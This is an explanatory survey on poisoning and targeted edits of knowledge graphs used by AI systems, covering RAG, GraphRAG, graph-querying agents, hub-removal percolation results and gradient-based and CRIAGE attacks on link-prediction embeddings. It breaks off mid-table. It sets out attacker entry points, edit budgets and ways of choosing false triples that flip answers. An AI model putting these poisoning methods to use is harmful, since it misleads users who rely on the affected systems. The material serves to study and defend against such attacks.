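# Robustness of knowledge graphs used by AI systems to targeted edits and manipulation

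## What a knowledge graph is, how AI systems read it, and who can change it

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts in which each fact links two named things. One example is Wikidata, the public database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. Research groups and software companies keep others for their own use. AI systems use knowledge graphs to predict missing facts, find evidence for answers and guide software agents. A graph can contain ordinary errors, such as typos and outdated entries. It can also contain targeted edits, which are additions, deletions or changes that somebody makes to affect particular outputs. Researchers call these edits poisoning when they affect the data that a system learns from or retrieves. Robustness here means how well a system's answers stay correct under targeted edits.

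The term "knowledge graph" has no agreed definition. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), a reference work, sorts the definitions into categories, the simplest of which describes a graph whose nodes represent entities and whose edges represent relationships between them. *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024) formally defines a knowledge graph as a set of entities, a set of relations, and a set of triples that combine them. A triple is one fact, written (subject, relation, object). An entity is anything that can be a subject or object, such as a person, a disease or a computer program. The relation is the label on the edge, and the order matters because "A uses B" differs from "B uses A".

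A graph of seven triples about malware illustrates the remaining terms. Its central path is the running example in *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The other facts come from *Process Injection* (2020) and *Stuxnet* (2020), two entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

- (Stuxnet, uses, DLL Injection)
- (Duqu, uses, DLL Injection)
- (BlackEnergy, uses, DLL Injection)
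- (DLL Injection, mitigated by, Behavior Prevention on Endpoint)
- (DLL Injection, kind of, Process Injection)
- (Stuxnet, uses, Rootkit)
- (Stuxnet, targets, industrial control systems)

Stuxnet, Duqu and BlackEnergy are malware. DLL injection runs hostile code inside another program's process, and Behavior Prevention on Endpoint is security software that blocks suspicious sequences of behaviour.

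The degree of an entity is the number of links it has. DLL Injection has degree 5, Stuxnet has degree 3 and the other six entities have degree 1, so the average is 1.75. DLL Injection is a hub, an entity whose degree is far above its graph's average. The imbalance is much greater in the real catalogue, MITRE ATT&CK, which lists more than 60 users of the technique and only one mitigation for it.

How to mitigate Stuxnet is a two-hop question because answering it takes two triples, one linking Stuxnet to DLL Injection and one linking DLL Injection to Behavior Prevention on Endpoint. A bridge is a link or entity that the path from a question to its answer must cross. Here both links are bridges, and so is DLL Injection. Deleting (Stuxnet, uses, DLL Injection) breaks the answer only for Stuxnet, whereas deleting the mitigation link breaks it for Stuxnet, Duqu and BlackEnergy. Deleting the link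 to Rootkit affects none of the three answers.

### Three ways of reading a graph

Suppose an attacker adds one false triple to this graph: (DLL Injection, mitigated by, User Training). The effect depends on how an AI system uses the graph.

An embedding model represents every entity and relation as a vector, a list of numbers, and computes a score for any triple from the vectors of its parts. Training adjusts the numbers so that triples in the graph score higher than triples outside it. The usual task is link prediction, in which the model is given an incomplete triple such as (DLL Injection, mitigated by, ?) and ranks every candidate entity by score. Training graphs can be very large. One Wikidata benchmark in *What is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?* (2021) has 17,137,181 links among 2,500,604 entities, an average degree of nearly 14. Training treats the false triple as one more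 example to fit, which tends to raise the rank of User Training as a remedy. Because other triples share the same vectors, the false triple can also shift predictions about facts the attacker did not edit. Neither adding the false triple nor deleting it later affects the model until someone retrains it.

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, leaves the language model unchanged and alters what goes into its prompt. A retriever fetches material related to the question, and the language model uses both to write an answer. Soman, Rose and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical knowledge graph-optimized prompt generation for large language models*, built such a system on SPOKE, a biomedical graph with 42 million nodes and 160 million links. Their system identifies the disease in a question, matches it to a node, fetches the node's neighbours and turns each triple into a short English sentence. It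 then keeps the sentences whose similarity to the question is above a fixed minimum and in the top quarter for that disease. In such a system, the false triple can affect the answer only if it passes this selection. It then appears in the prompt as a sentence like any other, possibly next to the true one.

Many organisations have documents but no graph. GraphRAG is the family of RAG systems that extract a graph from text and retrieve from it. The original product is Microsoft GraphRAG, and LightRAG is an open-source alternative. A language model extracts entities and relations from the documents, and the retriever searches the resulting graph, usually together with the original passages. An attacker who can only supply documents cannot insert a triple directly, so the language model has to extract the false fact from those documents before the retriever can find it in the graph.

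An agent is a language model equipped with tools, which may include a graph database. It writes a query in a formal language such as Cypher, and the database returns whatever matches. A query for the mitigations of DLL Injection would return the false entry, User Training, beside the genuine one every time until someone removed it. Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) stress in *Oracle Poisoning* that, unlike RAG, such a query involves no similarity ranking. An attacker therefore doesn't need to make a false entry rank highly, and a defence that looks for unusual retrieval scores has no scores to check. Some systems fall between the two types. Soman and colleagues also tested a RAG variant in which the language model writes the Cypher query, and found that slight changes to the prompt could produce incorrect queries even without an attacker.

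### Who can write, and where

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) classifies attacks by where they first intervene. Its knowledge poisoning category covers malicious content that enters a corpus, file, graph or memory before retrieval. This content can persist across queries and sessions. For knowledge graphs, four entry points matter most.

| Entry point | Who can write there | Access needed | Systems affected |
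|---|---|---|---|
| Public source, such as a wiki | An anonymous or registered editor | Permission to edit a page; some wikis require no account | Any system that copies the source into a training graph, a document index or a database |
| Document collection | An author of indexed documents | A route into the collection, such as a shared folder or a website that the indexer visits | RAG and GraphRAG |
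| Graph database | An insider, or an outsider with an insider's credentials | Write permission on the database | Agents that query it; RAG systems and embedding models that use its contents |
| Upstream supplier | A compromised data provider or import process | Control of data before the operator receives it | All three uses |

*Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) includes three of these routes in the threat model for its RAG experiment: a wiki edit, an upload to a shared repository and the compromise of an upstream source. In this model, the attacker needs no knowledge of the system that will later read the text. Access to a database may also be easier to obtain than the term "insider" implies. In the production system that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues examined, the agents' tools connected through a shared session without separate permissions for each user, so any authenticated session could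 write as well as read. An outsider could gain the same access by persuading an authorised user to run a prepared query.

A document author can add a false claim that competes with a true fact but normally cannot remove the fact. In the example, User Training would have to compete with Behavior Prevention on Endpoint. Someone with full write access to the database can delete the true link and leave only the false one, or change a property of an existing entry without adding a node.

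Suppliers are the hardest group to survey because there can be so many of them. SPOKE combines 41 biomedical databases, each with its own curators and procedures. Soman and colleagues note that most of its content comes from systematic experimental measurement, and they exclude links between genes and diseases that rest on text mining. This makes it harder for fabricated literature to affect the graph, but it does not protect against a compromised database. To trace such a problem, an operator needs provenance, the record of where a fact came from, who entered it and when. *Desiderata for a biomedical knowledge network* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every assertion in a biomedical graph carry its source, extraction method and type of evidence. Graphs extracted from text can lack this record even when the underlying documents have one. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative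 Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports that the descriptions of entities and relations in a LightRAG graph carried no document provenance.

### Measuring an attack

The edit budget is the number of triples, passages or words, depending on the study, that an attacker may change. Korn allowed one document per question in a collection of about 2.68 million passages, and He allowed one, three or five false passages per question. One scenario in *Oracle Poisoning* needed three new nodes in a graph of 42 million. The percentage of the graph changed, almost zero in that scenario, is a poor guide to difficulty because an edit matters if it lies on a path that questions use. For example, a single false mitigation for DLL Injection, a hub in the graph, reaches every piece of malware linked to it. Liang and colleagues therefore also report how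 many questions each item of false text affects, which averaged between 2.3 and 3.4 when GPT-4o wrote the text.

Three rates describe the outcome. Attack success rate is the share of attacked questions on which the attacker achieves their goal, as each study defines it. Clean accuracy is accuracy without an attack. Refusal rate is the share of questions that a system declines to answer.

Results are hard to compare mainly because studies define the attacker's goal differently. For example, suppose ten questions each ask how to mitigate a different piece of malware that uses DLL Injection. The correct answer is always Behavior Prevention on Endpoint, and the attacker wants the answer to be User Training. The table gives invented results for one attack, scored under three rules.

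| Result under attack | Questions | Any wrong answer | Attacker's answer appears in the text | Attacker's answer given as true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer that mentions User Training and rejects it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| User Training | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Some other wrong answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack success rate | 10 | 60% | 40% | 30% |

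Under the three rules, the same ten responses produce success rates of 60, 40 and 30 percent. All three rules are in use, with variations. Liang and colleagues count an attack without a chosen answer as successful whenever the response differs from the correct answer, and an attack with a chosen answer as successful when the response matches that answer. *InceptionRAG* (2026) counts a success when the attacker's answer, or a paraphrase of it, appears anywhere in the response. He applies a stricter test, which requires the response to omit the correct value, contain the attacker's value and not be a refusal.

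Counting any wrong answer as a success can give nearly the same rate as counting only the attacker's chosen answer. On medical questions, the attack by Liang and colleagues succeeded 75.8 percent of the time by the first count and, in a version adapted to produce a chosen answer, 73.8 percent by the second. The differences were smaller on their other three datasets. It can matter more whether a response counts when it mentions the attacker's answer without endorsing it. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) scored a system's saved responses to 100 questions, each attacked with one false passage, in two ways. A text match found the attacker's answer in 60 responses, but a language model used as a judge classified only 35 as endorsing it. With a defence called TrustRAG in place, the text match still gave 60, which would suggest that the defence had no effect, while the judge's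 count was 11. The judge's counts are also uncertain, because it could not decide on 9 of the undefended responses and 10 of the defended ones.

Studies also calculate percentages from different totals. Korn includes only questions that a system answered correctly before the attack. If the "other wrong answer" in the example was already wrong by then, that rule leaves nine questions, and the attacker's answer accounts for 33 percent of them instead of 30. Studies define clean accuracy differently too. Liang and colleagues report 100 percent, but they measure whether questions outside the attack keep the same answers after poisoning. Their figure shows a lack of side effects and cannot be compared with the roughly 92 percent of correct answers that Korn records for three systems on unpoisoned data.

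Refusals should be reported in a separate column. If a defence made the system decline all ten questions, the success rate would fall to zero under the strictest rule and rise to 100 percent under "any wrong answer", though the user would get no answers in either case. In He's experiments, with every defence that included checking answers against their cited evidence, the system refused between 69 and 80 percent of poisoned questions.

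### Connection, retrieval and adoption

An edit can cause damage at different stages, and a result about one stage does not apply to the next, so it helps to ask three questions separately.

If an attacker deletes the mitigation link for DLL Injection, the graph no longer has a path from Stuxnet to its remedy. The deletion leaves a gap but no false statement for anyone to detect. The system may then refuse to answer or fall back on whatever the language model learned in training.

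Adding User Training leaves every existing path in the graph intact. The false fact is harmless to a RAG system that never retrieves it, however persuasive its wording.

A model that retrieves a false fact does not necessarily give it as the answer. The thesis tested LightRAG on 150 questions about UK building regulations, and with a single false passage per question, the system retrieved the poisoned content every time. Even with five false passages per question, the attack succeeded on only 22 percent of the questions. The thesis also cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which systems retrieved false triples for most attacked questions but used them in only about half of those answers.

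The system's design strongly affects this last stage. Korn ran the same single-document attack on 921 questions against several systems built on the same language model. It succeeded 81.9 percent of the time against a plain RAG system and 24.4 percent against a design in which the model writes programs to inspect a larger body of text. The systems also differed in what text they read, so adoption alone cannot explain the whole difference. But Korn separated retrieval from adoption and found that, for three of the four designs tested, most of the attack's advantage over a plainly written false passage came from wording that discredited the correct sources rather than from better retrieval.

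## What happens to a network when its most connected nodes are removed

Deleting an entity from a knowledge graph also deletes every triple that contains it. If the entity is a hub, other entities may lose their only connection to one another. Physicists measured this effect around 2000 on maps of the Internet and the web, and later researchers applied the same test to other networks, including a library of formal mathematics. The test is based on percolation theory, which studies when a network breaks into disconnected parts as its nodes or links disappear. The theory's central concept is the giant component, a connected group of nodes that makes up a sizeable share of the network.

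### Random failures and attacks on hubs

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first, every pair of nodes had the same chance of a link, so most nodes had a degree close to the average of 4. They grew the second by adding nodes one at a time, with each new node more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This produces a few hubs, while most nodes have few links. Researchers call a network scale-free if the share of nodes with degree k falls roughly in proportion to k^−α, for a fixed exponent α.

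They then removed nodes either at random, to imitate failures, or from most to least connected, to imitate an attack. In the network with hubs, removing 5 percent of nodes at random left the average distance between nodes unchanged, because most of the removed nodes had few links. Removing the most connected 5 percent doubled the distance. In the network without hubs, the order of removal made no substantial difference.

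The same tests on a map of the Internet and a sample of the web gave similar results. The table shows the share of nodes whose removal broke each network into small fragments.

| Network | Nodes | Random removal | Most connected nodes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, without hubs | 10,000 | about 28% | about 28% |
| Artificial, with hubs | 10,000 | no clear breaking point | about 18% |
| Internet map | 6,209 | large cluster survives high rates of removal | about 3% |
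| Web sample | 325,729 | large cluster survives high rates of removal | 6.7% |

Food webs, in which the nodes are species, follow the same pattern. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review by Albert and Barabási, reports that they break apart after around 95 percent of species are removed at random, or after around 20 percent if the most connected species are removed first.

### Why hubs matter so much

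Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, explained the pattern with a short calculation. It uses one number, κ, which is the mean of the squared degrees divided by the mean degree:

κ = ⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩

A giant component exists if κ is greater than 2. This rule is called the Molloy–Reed condition, after the two researchers who derived it in 1995 by a different method.

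κ is the average degree of the nodes reached by following randomly chosen links. It is higher than the ordinary average degree because a node with 100 links is 100 times as likely to be reached this way as a node with one link. One of the links at each node reached is the link just followed, so a path can continue only if the node has at least one more. This is why a connected cluster keeps growing only if κ is above 2. Hubs raise κ sharply because the formula squares their degrees.

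Now suppose that a fraction p of the nodes fails at random. Each link of a surviving node remains with probability 1 − p, which changes κ to κ(1 − p) + p. Setting this expression equal to 2 gives the fraction f at which the giant component disappears:

f = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

In a scale-free network with an exponent α of 3 or less, κ keeps rising as the network grows, so f approaches 100 percent. For the Internet, which has an exponent of about 2.5 and more than a million nodes, Cohen and colleagues calculated that over 99 percent of the nodes would have to fail before the network broke apart. In their simulations of networks with an exponent of 3.5, this happened when about 50 percent of the nodes failed.

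*Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2001) extended the method to the removal of hubs. An attack removes the nodes with the highest degrees, and the surviving nodes lose their links to those hubs. In a randomly wired network, losing these links is equivalent to deleting link-ends at random, and the share deleted equals the share of link-ends that belonged to the hubs. (Every link has two ends, so the number of link-ends is the sum of all the degrees.)

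Consider a graph of 1,000 entities, of which 990 have degree 3 and 10 have degree 100.

1. The mean degree is (990 × 3 + 10 × 100) / 1,000 = 3.97. The mean squared degree is (990 × 9 + 10 × 10,000) / 1,000 = 108.91. Dividing gives a κ of about 27.4, so f is 1 − 1/26.4, or about 0.96.
2. The hubs hold 1,000 of the 3,970 link-ends, about 25 percent. After an attacker removes the hubs, each link-end of the other entities remains with a probability of about 0.75.
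3. The remaining entities all started with degree 3, so κ would be 3 if they had lost no links. With the losses it is 3 × 0.75 + 0.25, or about 2.5, and f is 1 − 1/1.5, or about 0.33.

| | Original graph | 10 random entities removed (on average) | 10 hubs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 1,000 | 990 | 990 |
| Mean degree | 3.97 | 3.93 | 2.24 |
| κ | 27.4 | 27.2 | 2.5 |
| Further random loss that breaks the graph (f) | 96% | 96% | 33% |

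By the same theory, about 96 percent of the entities left after the attack still belong to the giant component, but this graph has lost most of its tolerance for further damage.

The size of the attack also depends on whether one counts entities or links. Ten hubs are 1 percent of the entities, but removing them deletes about 44 percent of the links, because a link disappears if either of its ends is a hub. An attacker whose edits are counted in triples would need roughly 870 deletions.

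Removing the most connected nodes makes paths longer before the graph breaks apart. Cohen and colleagues found that the average distance within the largest cluster normally grows with the logarithm of the cluster's size, but near the breaking point it grows with the square root. An AI system that searches only two or three hops from the entity in a question could therefore miss an answer that is still connected to that entity by a longer route.

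All these formulas assume that the network is wired at random, apart from the degrees of its nodes, and that closed loops are rare enough to ignore. Real graphs can be much more fragile or much more robust than the formulas predict. Suppose the 990 small entities formed ten separate groups, each joined to the others only through its own hub. The degrees could be almost the same as in the example, but removing the ten hubs would leave ten disconnected groups.

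### Tests on larger networks

A recent test comes from Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in the programming language Lean so that a computer can check every proof. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analyses the library both as 7,563 files, called modules, that import one another and as 308,129 definitions and theorems that cite one another. Either version resembles a knowledge graph with a single relation, "depends on".

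Removing the five most widely imported modules left 7,530 of the 7,563 connected, or over 99 percent. To test larger losses, Li and colleagues ranked modules by PageRank, which gives a node a high score if other high-scoring nodes link to it. Removing the top 20 percent left 58 percent of the original modules connected. Removing 20 percent at random left 80 percent connected, the maximum possible.

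The network of definitions and theorems was less affected by small attacks and more affected by large ones. Deleting any one of the 30 items with the highest PageRank disconnected at most 6 of about 308,000 others. The table shows the share of the original items that remained connected after larger deletions.

| Items removed | At random | Highest PageRank first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.0% | 97.5% |
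| 5% | 95.0% | 86.8% |
| 10% | 89.9% | 72.2% |
| 20% | 79.9% | 46.1% |

Targeted removal does more damage than random removal here, but the gap is small until the attacker has deleted thousands of items. One reason is that many modules import a file directly even though they would also receive it through another import. When Li and colleagues took out these redundant links first, removing the same number of top modules split the network into 56 pieces instead of 29.

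The Mathlib study also tested whether the library is scale-free. A power law with a cutoff at high degrees fitted the number of citations each item receives from other items better than a pure power law did. It would therefore be unsafe to apply a scale-free model's breaking point to a graph just because the graph has hubs.

Ranking nodes by degree does not always find the most damaging targets. In *Robustness of Social Networks*, Boldi, Rosa and Vigna (2011) removed nodes from two web graphs, with about 40 million and 100 million pages, and from four other networks, including film actors linked by shared films and users of the LiveJournal blogging site. They then counted the pairs of nodes still connected by a directed path. They compared removal methods by the share of links removed, because comparing them by the number of nodes removed favours methods that start with high-degree nodes.

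Pages were deleted from the graph of Italian web pages until 30 percent of all links were gone. Deleting the pages with the most outgoing links first left 75 percent of the pairs of pages connected, and deleting pages at random left 45 percent. A third method divided the graph into tightly linked clusters and first removed, from each cluster, the page with the most neighbours in other clusters, which left only 2 percent of the pairs connected. The social networks were much more resistant, and the cluster method disconnected about half of their pairs or fewer.

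This seems to contradict the result of Albert and colleagues, who also removed web pages in order of outgoing links and saw their sample collapse after losing 6.7 percent of its pages. But the two studies measured different things. Albert and colleagues measured removals by the number of nodes, and Boldi and colleagues conclude that the earlier study must also have ignored the direction of links, which is hard to justify for hyperlinks because a reader cannot follow one backwards. The graphs in the later study were also more than a hundred times larger.

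Other results vary just as widely. *Variable-Based Network Analysis of Datasets on Data Exchange Platforms* (2020) compared two networks of datasets as they lost nodes, starting with the most connected. One began to collapse only after losing 40 percent of its nodes, whereas connectivity in the other dropped sharply at 5 percent.

Two studies of facts scattered across the web are closer to the case of a graph built from documents. *An Analysis of Structured Data on the Web* (2012) linked entities such as books and businesses to the websites that mention them. After the ten sites that mention the most entities were removed, over 99 percent of entities identified by ISBN or phone number were still connected, as were over 90 percent of those identified by homepage. *Scatter Networks*, an earlier study of web pages about melanoma, found that the network of pages and facts held up well when pages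 were removed at random, but removing the pages with the most facts did much more damage. However, the pages that mattered most for connection were those on many of the shortest paths.

### Cascades after hub removal

Hubs can also block the spread of a change. In the preprint *Compounding Vulnerability*, Cachero (2026) studied both roles in artificial networks of 2,000 nodes, grown the same way as Albert and colleagues' scale-free network. Removing the 10 percent of nodes with the most links raised the share of links needed to hold the network together from 17.4 percent to 77.6 percent.

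For the second role, Cachero used a model in which a node becomes active once a set share of its neighbours is active. With the share set at 22 percent, a node with four neighbours needs only one active neighbour, while a hub with 50 needs 11. Hubs therefore tend to stop a cascade that starts from a single node. The average cascade reached 0.86 percent of the network before the hubs were removed and 23.1 percent afterwards.

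The effect appeared when the required share was between about 20 and 25 percent. At 10 percent, removing hubs instead made cascades smaller, because it also removed the links along which they spread. In five real networks, the largest average cascades after hub removal reached only about 1 to 6 percent of the nodes, up from less than 0.1 percent.

The percolation result applies to a knowledge graph to the extent that its pattern of links resembles the model's. The cascade result is harder to apply, because a false triple does not make neighbouring triples false. A graph that only stores facts therefore has no such cascade. A similar cascade might occur in a system that infers new facts from existing ones and writes them back into the graph, but Cachero did not test one.

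### How far this applies to knowledge graphs

Few, if any, published experiments appear to have removed hubs from Wikidata, DBpedia (a graph extracted from Wikipedia) or Freebase (a public graph that Google has closed) and measured what remains connected. The nearest work concerns the Web of Data, a collection of linked public datasets. In *Finding the achilles heel of the web of data*, Guéret, Groth and colleagues (2010) cite earlier findings that this collection depends on a small number of central hubs. They developed methods to measure and repair this weakness and applied them to a large sample of the data. Researchers have also removed nodes from metabolic and protein networks, but links in those networks represent reactions and physical interactions between molecules, while a biomedical knowledge graph mixes many kinds of fact.

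Without direct experiments, the classical results can only suggest how a knowledge graph would behave. There are several reasons for caution.

Most importantly, connectivity ignores what the links mean. In the malware graph from the previous section, deleting the link between DLL Injection and its mitigation disconnects only one of the eight entities. By the measure used in percolation studies, 87.5 percent of the graph remains connected. Yet the deletion breaks all three answers about mitigation. A path still runs from Duqu through DLL Injection to BlackEnergy, but it shows only that the two programs use the same technique.

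The direction of links matters too. *A Graph Analysis of the Linked Data Cloud* (2009) mapped 86 datasets from the Web of Data. All of them were connected if direction was ignored. When paths had to follow the direction of the links, the network split into 31 parts, and datasets could all reach one another only within the same part. The largest part contained 37 datasets, and 26 parts contained only one. Boldi and colleagues' objection about hyperlinks applies less strongly to a graph database, where a query can follow a link either way. For example, a query can start at DLL Injection and list the malware that uses it. The right test therefore depends on the queries a system makes.

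Link direction also complicates the definition of a hub. *The Structure and Dynamics of Knowledge Graphs, with Superficiality* (2023), a study of Wikidata and of the French national library's graph, counts an entity's links as a subject separately from its links as an object. An entity that many triples point to can have few facts of its own. Some of these entities are categories, such as Wikidata's item for "human", which the entries for individual people link to. Deleting that item would remove an enormous number of links and many short paths, but it would not affect the answer to a question about where somebody was born.

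Mathlib has the same problem. Its most cited item, with 89,936 citations, is code that Lean uses to interpret numerals. The statement that everything equals itself comes second, while the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a well-known result in number theory, is not in the top 100. An attacker who deleted the most cited items first would start with the basic workings of the language.

Other measures of importance pick different nodes. Betweenness counts how many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass through a given node, so nodes that bridge parts of the network tend to score high. In the malware graph, Stuxnet lies on 11 of the 21 paths between pairs of other entities if direction is ignored, but on none if direction counts, because no link points to it. In Mathlib, the top-ten lists by citations, PageRank and betweenness have almost nothing in common, and no item appears in all three.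 The items with the highest betweenness include steps in the construction of the real numbers, which connect algebra to analysis.

None of these measures considers whether another node could replace the one removed. Cai, Miller and colleagues (2025) argue in *UniqueRank* that a network often recovers from losing an important node because a similar node nearby can take its place. They rank each node by its position and by how unusual its attributes are. In tests on terrorist, social and supply chain networks, they removed nodes and then tried to replace them. Efficiency often fell more when they chose the nodes by this ranking than by other methods. In a knowledge graph, the replacement could be a second triple that supports the same answer. For example, if the broader category Process Injection had its own link to Behavior Prevention on Endpoint, a system that checked the category could still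 find the remedy after the direct link was removed.

The effect of a deletion on an answer also depends on how the system treats missing facts. *An Error Taxonomy for Property Graph Data* (2026) distinguishes the closed-world assumption, under which anything absent from the graph is false, from the open-world assumption, under which it is unknown. After an attacker deletes the mitigation link, a closed-world system would falsely report that DLL Injection has no mitigation, while an open-world system would report that it is unknown whether one exists.

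A graph can also lose many links with little effect on the task it serves. *Athena* (2026) describes a system that predicts which software libraries a security vulnerability affects, using a knowledge graph. The F1 score for its top prediction, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, fell from 0.724 with the full graph to 0.674 after the loss of 30 percent of the known links between vulnerabilities and libraries. The test treated the missing links as noise, so an attacker who chose which links to delete might do more damage.

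Conversely, a connected graph can contain false facts. Replacing the object of a triple with a wrong entity keeps the number of links the same and may not disconnect anything. *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* (2024) compared the two kinds of damage by giving language models small parts of a graph in which some nodes had been randomly deleted or replaced. Replacement reduced answer quality more than deletion did. The models, ChatGPT and two versions of Vicuna, are old, and the changes were random, so the effect may differ in size for current systems or deliberately chosen edits. Still, the comparison suggests that an attacker who wants wrong answers may gain more by changing facts than by removing hubs.

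## Edits to graphs that train link-prediction models

Edits to the training graph change the vectors that a link-prediction model uses to rank candidates, so an attacker can change the model's predictions without disconnecting any part of the graph. Researchers developed the basic attacks between 2019 and 2021. Later studies applied similar methods to security and medical graphs and to models that also use text.

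### How a model ranks candidates

Let h, r and t be the vectors of a triple's subject, relation and object. (The letters stand for head, relation and tail.) TransE, one of the oldest embedding models, treats a relation as a movement from the subject to the object. Its score is the negative distance between the place where that movement ends and the object:

score = −‖h + r − t‖

The best possible score is zero, when h + r lands exactly on t. DistMult multiplies the three vectors number by number and adds up the products:

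score = h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + … + hₖrₖtₖ

For example, h = (1, 2), r = (1, 0.5) and t = (2, 1) give a score of 2 + 1 = 3. Swapping h and t also gives 3, because the order of multiplication makes no difference. DistMult therefore cannot distinguish "A uses B" from "B uses A", and one of the attacks below exploits this weakness.

To test a model, researchers hide some true triples, have the model complete them and record the rank of the correct entity. They normally leave out other candidates that would also make a known true triple. The usual summary is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, which is the average of 1/rank. Ranks of 1, 2 and 10 give (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.53. MRR is most sensitive to changes at the top of the list. Falling from first place to second lowers a triple's reciprocal rank by 0.5, while falling from tenth to eleventh lowers it by less than 0.01. Another measure, Hits@k,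 is the share of correct entities ranked in the first k places.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The attacker chooses edits, but the operator's training process decides what those edits do. This makes poisoning a problem with two levels. For a target fact that the attacker wants to push down, it is:

- Outer level: choose an edited graph G′, which differs from the original by at most M triples, so that the target's score under the vectors θ(G′) is as low as possible.
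- Inner level: θ(G′) are the vectors that training produces from G′.

To promote a false fact, the attacker instead makes its score as high as possible. An exact solution would require retraining the model once for every possible edit. In *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019) report up to 4.5 million candidate additions for a single target in YAGO3-10, a general-knowledge graph with about 123,000 entities. Practical attacks therefore estimate the effect of retraining.

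A small TransE example shows the attacker's goal. Suppose the model must complete (DLL Injection, mitigated by, ?) using two-dimensional vectors. DLL Injection is at h = (1, 0) and the relation is r = (0, 1), so h + r is (1, 1). The true answer, Behavior Prevention on Endpoint, is at (1, 1), and another candidate, User Training, is at (1, 0.7). If an added triple about DLL Injection moves h to (1, −0.4) during retraining, h + r becomes (1, 0.6), which is closer to User Training than to the true answer.

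| Candidate | Position | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior Prevention on Endpoint | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.4 |
| User Training | (1, 0.7) | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The ranking flips, although the added triple mentions neither candidate.

The pull depends on how many other triples involve DLL Injection. Suppose that training minimises the squared distances and only h can move. If n existing triples all fit best with h at (1, 0) and the added one fits best with h at (1, −0.8), h settles at their average, which is 0.8/(n + 1) below its starting point. One existing triple gives the shift of 0.4 used above. The ranking flips only if the shift is more than 0.15, so the attack works only if there are at most four existing triples. Real models have hundreds of dimensions and every vector can move, but in the experiments below, entities with many facts also tend to be harder to shift.

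### Shifting a vector along the gradient

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, start with a model trained on the clean graph. They use the gradient of the target's score to find the direction in which moving an entity's vector would reduce that score fastest. They then score every possible edit by how much it should help move the vector that way. A good triple to delete fits the entity's current position well and the desired position badly, because it helps hold the vector in place, whereas a good triple to add fits the desired position well and the current one badly.

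In the TransE example, the desired shift is 0.4 downwards. Adding the triple (DLL Injection, mitigated by, X), with X at (1, 0.2), would help because X is now 0.8 from h + r and would be 0.4 away after the shift. Using an entity at (1, 1.8) would move the vector upwards instead.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 100 randomly chosen facts from each of two benchmarks, WN18 and FB15k. WN18 comes from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations, and FB15k comes from Freebase. For each fact, the attack could delete one triple or add six in WN18, and delete four or add eight in FB15k. The table shows MRR after retraining. The random edits involve the same entity as the attack's edits. TransR and RESCAL are other embedding models.

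| Graph and model | No attack | Random deletions | Chosen deletions | Random additions | Chosen additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18, TransE | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| WN18, TransR | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| WN18, RESCAL | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| FB15k, TransE | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| FB15k, TransR | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| FB15k, RESCAL | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

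Deleting one well-chosen triple severely damaged link prediction on WN18. On FB15k, where entities have more facts on average, four deletions did less damage, and eight chosen additions did barely more damage than random ones.

An attacker may want to avoid editing the target's own entities, since a careful operator would check those first. Zhang and colleagues also tested an indirect attack, which edits the facts of a neighbouring entity and relies on training to pass the effect to the target. It needed 5 to 60 edits per target and had much less effect than direct edits. In WN18, five indirect deletions reduced TransE's MRR from 0.39 to 0.35. Although removing hubs can break up a network, the method avoids routes through these entities because their many facts dilute the effect.

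### Estimating the effect of one triple

Pezeshkpour and colleagues limit the attacker to a single edit in their method, CRIAGE. It considers only triples that have the same object as the target, and assumes that the edit moves only that object's vector. For an added triple, the estimated change in the target's score is:

change ≈ (1 − φ) · z · H⁻¹ · z′

Here z combines the subject and relation vectors of the target, and z′ does the same for the added triple. In DistMult, each is the element-by-element product of the two vectors. φ is the probability the model gives the added triple before the edit. H is a matrix that measures how strongly the training data constrain the object's vector. An added triple therefore has the most effect if the model gives it a low probability and the data constrain the object's vector only weakly. The sign of the change depends on the directions of z and z′.

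The formula avoids retraining, but there are still millions of candidate edits to check. CRIAGE therefore calculates the ideal z′ first, then uses a small neural network to convert it into an actual subject and relation. On two graphs small enough to allow retraining, the formula's estimates ranked candidate edits almost as retraining did, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.99.

The next table shows Hits@1, in percent, before and after adding one false triple per target. ConvE is an embedding model that uses a neural network. The "close calls" are 100 facts that the model ranked first by the smallest margins, so their Hits@1 starts at 100 percent.

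| Graph and model | All facts, no attack | All facts, random | All facts, chosen | Close calls, random | Close calls, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO3-10, DistMult | 37.0 | 34.9 | 26.9 | 87.6 | 49.3 |
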